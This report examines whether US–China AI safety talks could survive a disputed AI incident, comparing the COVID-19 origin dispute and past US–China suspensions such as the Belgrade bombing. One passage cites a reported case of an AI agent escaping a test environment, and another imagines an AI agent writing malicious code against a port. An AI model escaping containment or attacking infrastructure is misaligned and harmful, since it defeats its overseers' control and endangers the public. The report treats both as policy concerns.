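# Disputed AI incidents and the survival of US–China talks on AI safety

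## The US–China channels on AI and what a disputed incident is

The United States and China began official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva in May 2024. The talks lapsed for two years and resumed in 2026. In late September 2026, at the end of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing AI dialogue and agreed to set up a separate communication channel for AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which the failure, theft, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes or threatens serious harm.

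In many such events, it is unclear who is responsible. Thousands of people may have downloaded the model used in a cyberattack. A developer may find that someone has copied its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model and allow anyone who has them to run it) but never learn who. A pathogen may show signs of engineering that fit several laboratories. If one government then blames the other and the other denies it, the new AI talks could stop just when both sides most need them. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 helped end cooperation between American and Chinese virologists in a similar way.

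A disputed incident could now disrupt US–China talks on AI. The two governments held no further round for more than two years after the Geneva meeting, so an incident in that time would have had little to interrupt. Such incidents have also become more likely. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, pointed out that frontier models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the talks should continue, citing an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped from a test into an environment at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September 2026 there was also an accusation over distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another.

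### From Geneva to Washington

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue in November 2023, and their envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as preparatory. Each side issued its own account, and there was no joint statement or project.

Explanations of why the talks produced little differ slightly. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that there was no technical expertise in the room. A National Security Council official and a State Department envoy led the American team, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Both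 accounts can be right if the American experts sat behind diplomats who had no authority over frontier models.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, travelled to China that August, and the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round never took place. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

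The Geneva channel then disappeared with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's staffing, and sums up the lesson as "a channel, not a process". Its explanation doesn't involve any AI incident or accusation. Talks of this kind can evidently lapse through neglect, which makes it harder to blame a disputed incident for the end of any later channel, because that channel might have lapsed anyway.

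President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 restarted the talks. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental AI dialogue. The US government published no matching statement at the time, but according to the newsletter aisafetychina, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked future talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

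The first session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) describes the talks as centred on trade and AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". It was the first only within that mechanism, since the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier.

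It also shows that trade negotiators now run the dialogue, rather than the diplomats of 2024 or arms-control officials. AI safety therefore sits beside export controls, the subject that by Singer's account pulled the Geneva meeting off course, and a dispute over chips or tariffs could spread to the AI talks without any AI incident. But the trade talks also cover things both leaders want. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) lists among them tariff cuts on roughly $30 billion of goods and a longer trade truce. Both sides would probably lose more by walking out of these talks than they did by letting the Geneva channel lapse.

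### One agreement in two wordings

The White House released its account of the Washington summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Chinese State Council released a list of eight outcomes on 26 September, the seventh of which is on AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two AI passages side by side, and they match almost clause for clause.

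| | White House text | Chinese text (Xinhua) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | the two countries "established" them | the two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | none | none |

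"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. It does not appear in the Chinese text. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a system far more capable than any human. Nobody in either government seems to read the agreement that way, so the difference is mostly one of style. But a government that did not want to answer an awkward message could still use the narrower meaning as a pretext and reply that the event involved no such system.

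The missing definition is the more serious gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Later reports suggest that the two governments have different kinds of incident in mind. At the September talks, the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, wrote instead about models that escape or slip out of control. Its post, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn republished (华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*), cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that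 the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The post's own list for that meeting included a common scale of risks, the kinds of incident to report, the deadline for reporting them and the consequences of failing to report.

An escaped model embarrasses both governments, and either can report one without accusing anybody. But the first message about an AI-driven attack on a bank may already be an accusation. If the channel covers only escapes, it excludes the events most likely to end the talks.

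Washington has also set a limit on how far the dialogue can go. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The same Chinese post called for more countries to join the discussion.

### The exchange due in November

No public report shows that the November exchange took place. Bessent and He spoke by video on 6 November, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), includes a complaint about American trade restrictions and doesn't mention AI. Four days later, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Bessent also said that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, and that they had agreed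 to set up a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The leaders met in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes Trump warning there against regulation while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business outlet, still carried a caption saying that the next dialogue was set for November. The dialogue may have taken place without publicity, been replaced by the leaders' meeting, or been postponed. Trump and Xi are likely to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

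### Unofficial dialogues

Several unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call Track II, run alongside the official talks and bring together experts who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's CISS run a long-standing one on AI and security, which Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* presents as support for both governments. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, convenes another set of meetings between American and Chinese AI experts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, since 2023. Participants in these groups can discuss an incident while their governments are not speaking, but they cannot commit a government to anything and rarely see the evidence behind a government's accusation.

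### Four questions behind "who did it?"

Attribution is a judgement about who caused an event. It can range from identifying the machine or laboratory used to identifying the government that ordered or tolerated the event, so it helps to divide attribution into four questions.

1. What happened? Did an attack, a theft or a release occur at all, or was it an accident, a software fault, a natural outbreak?
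2. Which system or laboratory was involved?
3. Who operated it?
4. Which government, if any, ordered or tolerated the act?

A disputed-attribution incident is a harmful event for which the governments concerned disagree about the cause or the responsible party. The disagreement can start at any of the four questions, and where it starts matters in practice.

In an invented case, the cranes at a large American port stop for three days. Engineers find malicious code in the control software, and the traces it left show that an AI agent wrote and adapted it during the attack. The agent ran on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Chinese specialists examine the same traces and agree on all of this. Washington then announces that a company in Chengdu ran the agent under contract to a Chinese ministry. Beijing replies that a criminal gang in a third country ran it from rented servers,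 that no Chinese official knew, and that the Americans have published no proof.

The two governments agree on the event and the model. They disagree about the operator, and therefore about the state behind the operator. More work on the model would not resolve this, because a downloadable model provides evidence of who developed it but almost none of who used it. Even if Beijing conceded that the Chengdu company was responsible, the ministry might have ordered the attack, known of it and done nothing, or failed to notice it. No forensic test can settle whether failing to notice the attack amounts to tolerating it, because that is partly a question about what states owe each other.

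Each claim about an incident also rests on a different kind of evidence. Anyone can see damage to a port. Identifying the model involved takes specialists, but specialists on both sides can repeat the work. Claims about who operated it tend to depend on payment records and accounts held in another jurisdiction, and claims that a government ordered it usually depend on intelligence that the accuser will not show. This last accusation does the most damage to the talks, and the accused side is least able to check it.

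Different offices hold these pieces, too. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who know how to evaluate models are not the ones with political authority. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates models, while intelligence agencies assess what rival states are doing. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. Technical teams from the two countries might well agree about the port's software while their superiors traded accusations, and so far neither government has publicly given such teams a place in the incident channel. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes joint review after incidents, but the September texts include only a promise to communicate.

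### Suspended, hollow or alive

Formal suspension is the clearest way a dispute like the one over the port could "end" the talks. A government announces that it will not attend, or cancels a round and names a condition for returning. Suspensions are easy to count because each has a date and a stated reason, though the stated reason may not be the real one.

Talks can also continue without substance. Delegations meet and read out prepared positions, and someone answers the line, but neither side tells the other anything it could not have read in a newspaper. Outsiders have trouble noticing this because the official language hardly changes. In its account of the Geneva meeting, translated by Geopolitechs, China said the two sides exchanged views "in-depth, professionally, and constructively", although the meeting produced no joint statement and no second round followed. For an incident channel,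 talks without substance may be worse than an open break, because each government could go on believing that it would receive a warning.

In this report, a channel survives if the two sides still exchange usable information after an accusation, about the disputed incident or at least about the next one. They need not agree on blame, and they may postpone a round of talks as long as the work resumes.

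The end of the Geneva channel fits none of these descriptions neatly. Nobody suspended it, and there were no further meetings that could have lacked substance. It belongs with the hollow cases because the two sides agreed to a second round but never held it. The silence about November 2026 could still mean a postponement or the start of another lapse, and outsiders can't tell the two apart for months.

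## How the COVID-19 origin dispute damaged scientific cooperation

Before the pandemic, American and Chinese virologists studied bat coronaviruses together. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese state laboratory, through EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York. The funding stopped in April 2020. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal support for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in China, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more infectious or harmful. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is an unusually well-documented example of how disagreement over the cause of an incident can damage a working relationship, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

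### Accusations before an inquiry

The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the Wuhan pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and cooperation held for some weeks. In February 2020 a joint mission of 25 experts, including Americans, spent nine days visiting hospitals, research institutes and other sites in China, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). They wanted to learn how the virus spread and how to treat it, and were not looking for its source.

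On 12 March Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. A few days later Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". By early May both Trump and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had said they had seen evidence that the virus came from the Wuhan institute, but neither released any.

American analysts were much less sure about the origin of COVID-19 than the public accusations suggested. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, an account by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know of records that Washington released in June 2026, quotes an analyst who in March 2020 wanted "a very high threshold" before anyone blamed gain-of-function research. On 27 May, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory judged that the Wuhan institute had everything it would have needed to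 modify a coronavirus and release it by accident. But the team gave equal weight to an accidental release of a modified virus, the escape of an unmodified virus from a laboratory, and natural emergence.

### The terms of July 2020

In May 2020 WHO's member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, asked WHO to identify the animal source of the virus and its route into humans. WHO and the Chinese government then negotiated terms for a joint study, which WHO set out on 31 July (WHO 2020). Investigators would begin in Wuhan by interviewing early patients and studying hospital records, death registers, stored blood, and the goods and animals sold at the Huanan seafood market. Longer studies would follow, perhaps elsewhere in China, in neighbouring countries or worldwide.

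The terms excluded no hypothesis, but the list of studies included no laboratory audit. Laboratory workers appeared only as one of several groups whose stored blood might be worth testing. China and WHO both had to approve the team's members. The investigators were to build on Chinese scientists' existing work, and the two sides would share "scientific findings", but the document did not settle who could see the raw data behind those findings.

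WHO probably could not have obtained much more from China. Good Morning America reported, when the study came under criticism, that WHO can enter a country only at the government's invitation. The Trump administration had also notified the United Nations in early July that the United States would leave WHO, which further weakened its bargaining position.

### The joint report and China's refusal

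Seventeen Chinese and seventeen international experts carried out the study between 14 January and 10 February 2021. The international members arrived more than a year after the first reports, when Chinese teams had already done most of the searching, and spent their first two weeks in quarantine. According to the joint report, which WHO (2021) published that March, 233 Wuhan health institutions had reviewed 76,253 patient records from October and November 2019. They identified 92 possible cases, but later tests and reviews ruled out all of them. The joint team still recommended repeating the records review because the reviewers had used a definition of the disease from the first weeks of the outbreak.

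The report rated four routes by which the virus could have reached people. It called spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", direct spread from the original host "possible-to-likely", spread through frozen food "possible", and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". According to Health Policy Watch, Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, told reporters that the members had debated until they reached a consensus. Because each side had the same number of experts, either could hold out against a rating it disliked. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what both sides could accept than of what the data supported.

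WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, immediately distanced himself from the laboratory rating. CIDRAP's *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump* reports that he was ready to send further missions with specialists. GPS Daily's *WHO chief toughens tone on China with lab probe call* reports that he also said the team had struggled to get raw data and that understanding the earliest cases would require records going back to at least September 2019. On the same day, the United States and 13 other governments issued a joint statement that supported the investigation but complained that it had started late and that the experts had lacked complete, original data and samples.

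Chinese participants described the same weeks differently. At a briefing transcribed in the National Health Commission's *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), Chinese team members said that nearly two months of further exchanges had produced consensus on the methods, findings and next steps. Chinese officials could thus see Tedros's remarks as an attempt to reopen a text that WHO's own experts had just agreed to.

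In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of Wuhan laboratories. Tedros said that the joint study had ruled out the laboratory theory too early and that laboratory accidents are common. The South China Morning Post's *China reviewing WHO proposal for new study into coronavirus origins* quoted an observer who thought Tedros was responding to clear guidance from the US administration, among others. On 22 July Zeng Yixin, deputy head of the National Health Commission, rejected the plan and accused its drafters of arrogance towards science. No second phase took place in China.

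In September 2021, Xinhua published a chronology of the WHO-convened experts' visit. China Daily's reprint, *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), says that China gave the experts all the help they needed.

### What WHO's advisory group could not obtain

WHO instead set up a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). When Tedros announced it in July 2021, he agreed with China that politics should stay out of the search and said he expected China to share all relevant data, according to Devex. SAGO's 27 members met 52 times over three and a half years and reported in June 2025.

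They had no original raw data from any source. WHO had asked China for more than 500 genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and the farms that supplied them, and staff health records and safety documents from Wuhan's laboratories. China had shared none of this, according to WHO's announcement of the report (2025). Beijing flatly refused inspections of the laboratories and proposed similar inspections in other countries where scientists had worked on coronaviruses.

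Western governments also withheld material. WHO asked for the data behind the US intelligence assessments and did not get them. The German government replied that its own report was not yet finished. SAGO therefore lacked both the records that might have cleared or implicated the Wuhan laboratories and the intelligence behind others' suspicions.

SAGO obtained one useful set of data almost by accident. In early 2023, foreign researchers found genetic sequences from the Huanan market that China's disease control agency had briefly placed in an international database. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* describes how WHO invited both the researchers and the agency to present their analyses. Some of the samples dated from January 2020, and some of these contained the virus together with DNA from several animal species. In its final report, SAGO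 called this the most compelling evidence so far for a jump from animals to people. For three years, China had withheld data that weakened the case against its own laboratory, although the data also cast suspicion on its wildlife trade.

SAGO concluded that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but China had decided much of what was available. The group lacked the evidence to rule out a laboratory accident or assess how likely one was. It also split before the report was published. Its Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked for their names to be removed from the report, a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication, and a Cuban member objected to any discussion of a laboratory incident.

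No later international finding has replaced this one. In a 2026 *Nature* comment, reprinted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members repeated that the origin cannot be known for certain without more information. WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) lists 24 candidates to continue the group's work until 2028.

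### Official positions that moved apart

American intelligence agencies have never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. When an agency favours one explanation with "low confidence", it means that its information is thin, fragmentary or of doubtful quality, not that the explanation is improbable.

| US body | Preferred explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies (2021) | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
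| FBI (2021) | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy (2023) | Laboratory incident | Low |
| CIA (2023) | Undecided | None given |
| CIA (January 2025) | Research-related origin | Low |

Every agency rejected the claim that the virus was a biological weapon, and nearly all rejected genetic engineering. The FBI and the Department of Energy reached their conclusions for different reasons, so the department's conclusion does not simply confirm the FBI's. The CIA changed its position in January 2025 after reassessing the intelligence it already had, without any new intelligence.

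The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page published that April, then presented a laboratory leak as the true origin without qualification. It argues that the virus has a feature unknown in nature, presumably the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein that helps the virus enter human cells. SAGO found that other coronaviruses have such sites. The page also asserts that all human cases go back to a single introduction, while SAGO cited genetic analyses that indicate two. The page's other points, about risky research in Wuhan and sick staff at the institute, are circumstantial and can be tested only with the records that China withholds.

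Less than two weeks later, China's State Council published a white paper on the subject. According to WHO's summary, the Chinese government considers the search inside China finished and believes that the virus arrived from abroad on frozen goods. SAGO disagreed that the search was finished and found no new evidence for the frozen-goods explanation. The white paper also suggested that the virus might have been circulating in the United States before the Wuhan outbreak. By the spring of 2025, each government had formally identified the other's country as a possible origin of the virus.

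They have not moved closer since. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), from the office of the US Director of National Intelligence, describes American-funded work in Wuhan as "now widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak". The papers released with that statement in June 2026 don't establish this. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists the Livermore report first, followed by emails, meeting papers and a scientific article on assembling DNA. In May 2026, a CIA officer testified that managers repeatedly altered or buried analysts' findings that favoured a leak, but acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The CIA dismissed the testimony as political theatre.

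### How blame closed off the evidence

Almost everything that could settle where the virus came from was in Wuhan: patient files, stored blood, laboratory notebooks, animal suppliers, and people who remembered the autumn of 2019. The Chinese government controlled access to all of it and was also the main suspect. No outside body could compel it to open the files, and no one else had copies.

When negotiators then designed the inquiry, both sides already knew which of them each part would hurt. After Pompeo's claims, a laboratory audit implied suspicion of Wuhan's laboratories. It would not have done so if WHO and China had agreed in 2018 to audit laboratories routinely after any unexplained outbreak. The July 2020 terms left out audits, and when WHO asked for them a year later, China could answer that the joint study had already rated a leak extremely unlikely.

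From then on, a request for data was hard to tell apart from an accusation. An epidemiologist would want to see staff sickness records for late 2019, but so would a prosecutor. In 2021, the US National Intelligence Council judged that Beijing's resistance partly reflected the Chinese government's own uncertainty about where an investigation might lead, and its frustration at foreign political pressure. A government that feared a leak would refuse such a request, and so might one that did not know whether a leak had occurred. The refusal was therefore weak evidence of guilt, but many people in Washington took it as strong evidence and pressed harder.

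Suspicion also spread to the scientists who might have kept some contact going, beginning with researchers at the Wuhan institute. Peter Daszak, the president of EcoHealth Alliance, sat on the international half of the joint team although his organisation had funded work at the institute, and critics held this against the whole study. Anthony Fauci had headed the NIH institute that paid for the grant. In July 2021 American officials considered asking him to review a draft assessment but decided against it because he would appear to have a conflict of interest. Five years later Republican senators were still questioning him about Wuhan, and he refused to answer, according to The Star's *Fauci refuses to answer questions at heated US Senate hearing* (2026). Democrats on the committee called the hearing a vendetta. The people who knew most about the joint research were no longer trusted to vouch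 for it, and younger virologists had good reason to avoid Chinese partners.

Chinese secrecy began before the American accusations, which weakens the claim that the accusations caused it. On 3 January 2020 the National Health Commission told laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples of the new virus and to publish nothing about it without permission. Fear of blame at home may have been enough to keep the records closed, whatever Trump or Pompeo said later. The accusations probably made the secrecy harder to reverse, but the record can't show that China would have opened the laboratories without them.

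Cooperation was also declining for reasons unrelated to the virus. The trade war began in 2018. That year NIH began questioning universities about researchers' undisclosed ties to China, and the Justice Department launched its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to the prosecution of several academics. The US Centers for Disease Control had cut its Beijing staff by about two-thirds before the outbreak, and PREDICT, an American virus-hunting programme with Chinese partners, was winding down by the autumn of 2019. These changes would have reduced joint virology research anyway, but they don't explain the timing or targets of the later restrictions. Americans could still join the WHO mission of February 2020, after nearly two years of tariffs. NIH ended the EcoHealth grant a week after a reporter asked Trump about money for the Wuhan laboratory and he promised to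 stop it. Later funding bans singled out the Wuhan institute and risky pathogen research, while the two governments renewed their general science agreement in December 2024, in a narrower form. The origin dispute seems to have turned an existing, gradual decline into a near-complete break in one field.

The WHO channel was no longer producing much usable information. Chinese scientists gave presentations to SAGO, letters went back and forth, and the group kept meeting, but it never received the key records.

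### Where AI incidents differ

An AI incident would usually leave evidence in more than one place. In the hypothetical attack on an American port, traces would remain in the port's systems, with the network operators, with the company that rented out the servers and perhaps with the firm hosting the model. Neither government could withhold all of this evidence, so the basic facts would be much harder to suppress than patient files in Wuhan. The advantage would be smaller if the attacker ran a downloaded model on private machines, and the evidence would do little to show who gave the order.

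Private companies would hold many of these records, so they could give evidence in a way that few companies could about COVID-19. An AI developer can publish its findings without waiting for diplomats. But it may also be the victim, a competitor of the firm it accuses, or a contractor to its own government, so the other side has reason to discount what it publishes. Laws also restrict how companies cooperate across borders. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, even if a Chinese cloud provider wants to clear its name.

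An inquiry as slow as the one into COVID-19 would struggle to investigate an AI incident. The terms of the COVID-19 inquiry were agreed about seven months after the first reports from Wuhan, and the international experts arrived more than a year after those reports. Officials may have to respond to an AI-driven attack within hours, while it is still going on, and an accusation can follow within days. Many services delete their logs after weeks or months, so a joint team that arrived a year later might find nothing left to examine, even if everyone had acted in good faith.

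Digital evidence is also easier to forge. Once the virus had spread, laboratories in dozens of countries sequenced it independently, and no government could have altered its genome in all those databases. But an intruder in a computer system can delete log entries or plant phrases and tools used by another country's hackers. An accused government can therefore claim that the accuser misread the evidence or that the evidence is fake. Cryptographic fingerprints can prove that nobody has changed a file since a certain date, but not that its contents were true to begin with.

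Unlike the virologists who studied COVID-19's origin, investigators of an AI incident who have a copy of the model can run it again under similar conditions and see whether it behaves the same way. The test won't be conclusive, since such systems rarely act identically twice, but specialists in both countries could run it separately and compare results.

The amount of blame at stake may matter as much as any of this. WHO puts the true toll of the pandemic at 20 million deaths or more, and estimates of the economic loss start at $11 trillion. No government would lightly accept responsibility for that. Causing a three-day port shutdown is a far smaller thing to admit, and most AI incidents so far have been smaller still. A pathogen designed with the help of AI would be the exception. The patients, samples and suspect laboratory might all be in one country again, with few copies of the evidence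 elsewhere.

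## When the United States and China have suspended talks

Joint virology research ended through funding bans and refused requests for data, and neither government announced a break. Governments usually suspend official talks more openly, with a spokesman who names the channel, gives a reason and sometimes says what would bring his side back. In more than half of the cases below, the two governments did not disagree about what had happened.

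| Trigger | Who suspended what | How long | How talks resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen crackdown, June 1989 | US: military contacts and arms sales | Contacts until autumn 1993 | President Clinton re-engaged China's leaders |
| Belgrade embassy bombing, May 1999 | China: senior military contacts, arms control talks, human rights dialogue, trade negotiations | 4 months (trade) to 29 months (human rights) | One channel at a time, alongside compensation |
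| Hainan aircraft collision, April 2001 | US: most military contacts | Main defence talks back in late 2002 | After visits by China's leaders |
| Taiwan arms sales, October 2008 and January 2010 | China: military exchanges | Several months each time | Gradually, with the dispute unsettled |
| Indictment of five Chinese officers, May 2014 | China: cyber working group | The group never met again | A new cyber agreement in September 2015 |
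| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China: three military channels cancelled, five other areas suspended | 3 months (climate) to 25 months (regional commanders) | After leaders' meetings in 2022 and 2023 |
| Chinese balloon over the US, February 2023 | US: secretary of state's visit. China: defence secretary's call | 4 months (visit) | The visit took place in June 2023 |
| Taiwan arms sales, July 2024 | China: arms control talks | Still suspended in January 2025, when President Biden left office | No resumption by then |
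| Taiwan arms sale, December 2025 | China: planning for a senior Pentagon visit (reported) | Planning restarted, then stalled again in May 2026 | Other military talks went ahead |

### The bombing in Belgrade

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 other people. Neither government disputed whose aircraft it was or who had ordered the strike, but they disagreed about whether anyone in Washington had known the building was an embassy.

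China had voted in the UN Security Council in March to halt the air campaign, and Chinese newspapers called the bombing a punishment for opposing it (Dumbaugh 2000, *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*). American officials apologised on 8 May, but China did not publicise any of their apologies until 11 May. In the meantime tens of thousands of people demonstrated outside American and other NATO missions, and a fire badly damaged the US consul general's residence in Chengdu.

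Washington and Beijing had had a hotline since 1998, but Clinton reportedly tried several times to telephone President Jiang Zemin, and Chinese officials turned him away until 14 May. Stanley Roth, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, called the delay "inexplicable" in Senate testimony reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999). A likely explanation is that Jiang could hardly accept an apology by telephone while his government's newspapers were keeping it from the public.

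On 10 May Beijing postponed senior military contacts and talks on arms control and proliferation, and suspended the human rights dialogue. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists Beijing's four demands: a public apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results, and severe punishment for those responsible. China also stopped negotiating its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) and closed Hong Kong to visiting American warships.

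Thomas Pickering, a US under secretary of state, took the American explanation to Beijing in mid-June. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the text of his presentation, traces the strike to three failures. The CIA had wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency and had its street address, but bombers need coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated the position from house numbers on parallel streets, wrongly assuming that they ran in the same sequence, and picked the embassy's location, about 300 metres from the real target. The databases that should have identified the building as an embassy still listed the embassy at its old address across the city. Because the databases drew on one another, cross-checking them did not reveal the mistake. Reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon then assumed that the location was right.

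One intelligence officer suspected the planners had picked the wrong building, though he did not think it was an embassy. He tried to raise his doubts with working-level contacts, but because of missed calls and a lack of follow-up, his doubts never reached a senior commander. Pickering said investigators had found no sign of a conspiracy or a "rogue element". He also argued that Washington had no motive for attacking the embassy, since it needed China's support in the Security Council to end the war.

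Beijing immediately rejected this account on five grounds. It said that the United States must have known where the embassy was, that it knew the layout of Belgrade's foreign missions, that nobody would locate a bombing target by such a method, that American databases were updated often and listed protected sites separately, and that so many reviewers could not all have missed the error. These objections all rest on the assumption that American intelligence was too competent to make such a mistake, and none is direct evidence of intent.

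In November 1999, however, the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that the Americans had deliberately bombed the embassy because it was helping the Yugoslav side, a claim that American and British officials denied, as War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* recounts. Suspicion also grew because, as Dumbaugh notes, the embassy was the only target that the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign. The agency may have had a special purpose, but it could equally have chosen badly because it had little practice at selecting bombing targets. Pickering's account is more complete, since it explains how each check failed, but it relies on records that the American government held and chose which to release. In Wuhan, two decades later, the positions were reversed, with China holding the records and Washington refusing to believe the explanation.

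The two governments agreed on compensation while still disputing the cause of the bombing. In July 1999 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. It called this a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability, while China still described the bombing as an internationally wrongful act. In December the United States agreed to seek $28 million from Congress for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American missions. The BBC reported that the deal removed a major obstacle to normal relations. Each government could agree to the same payments and explain them differently to its own public.

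Trade talks had already restarted in September, and the two countries signed their WTO agreement in November, a month before they settled the property claims. Senior defence talks resumed in January 2000 and arms control talks that July. The human rights dialogue, which China probably valued least, did not resume until October 2001.

The argument about blame outlasted most of the suspensions, and the talks resumed without the two governments ever agreeing on why NATO bombs hit the Chinese embassy. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. Pickering briefed the Chinese ambassador, and two days later Beijing again rejected the explanation and demanded punishment for those responsible, although the December settlement was based on the presumption that it would make no such demands. Washington declared the matter closed. On the bombing's 25th anniversary, Xi Jinping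 wrote about it in a Serbian newspaper, and Columbia Journalism Review's *NATO bombed a Chinese embassy* (2024) describes the fight over the story as ongoing.

### The collision near Hainan

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged American plane landed at a military airfield on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

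Each government blamed the other's pilot. China's Foreign Ministry said that the EP-3 had suddenly veered into the fighter. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, replied that the EP-3 was the size of an airliner, flew at about half the fighter's speed and had been flying straight. American officials later released photographs of Wang flying within about ten feet of their aircraft on earlier flights. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) concluded that he had probably misjudged a close pass. His earlier close passes make that plausible but don't prove what happened in the last seconds, and the Service works for the US Congress.

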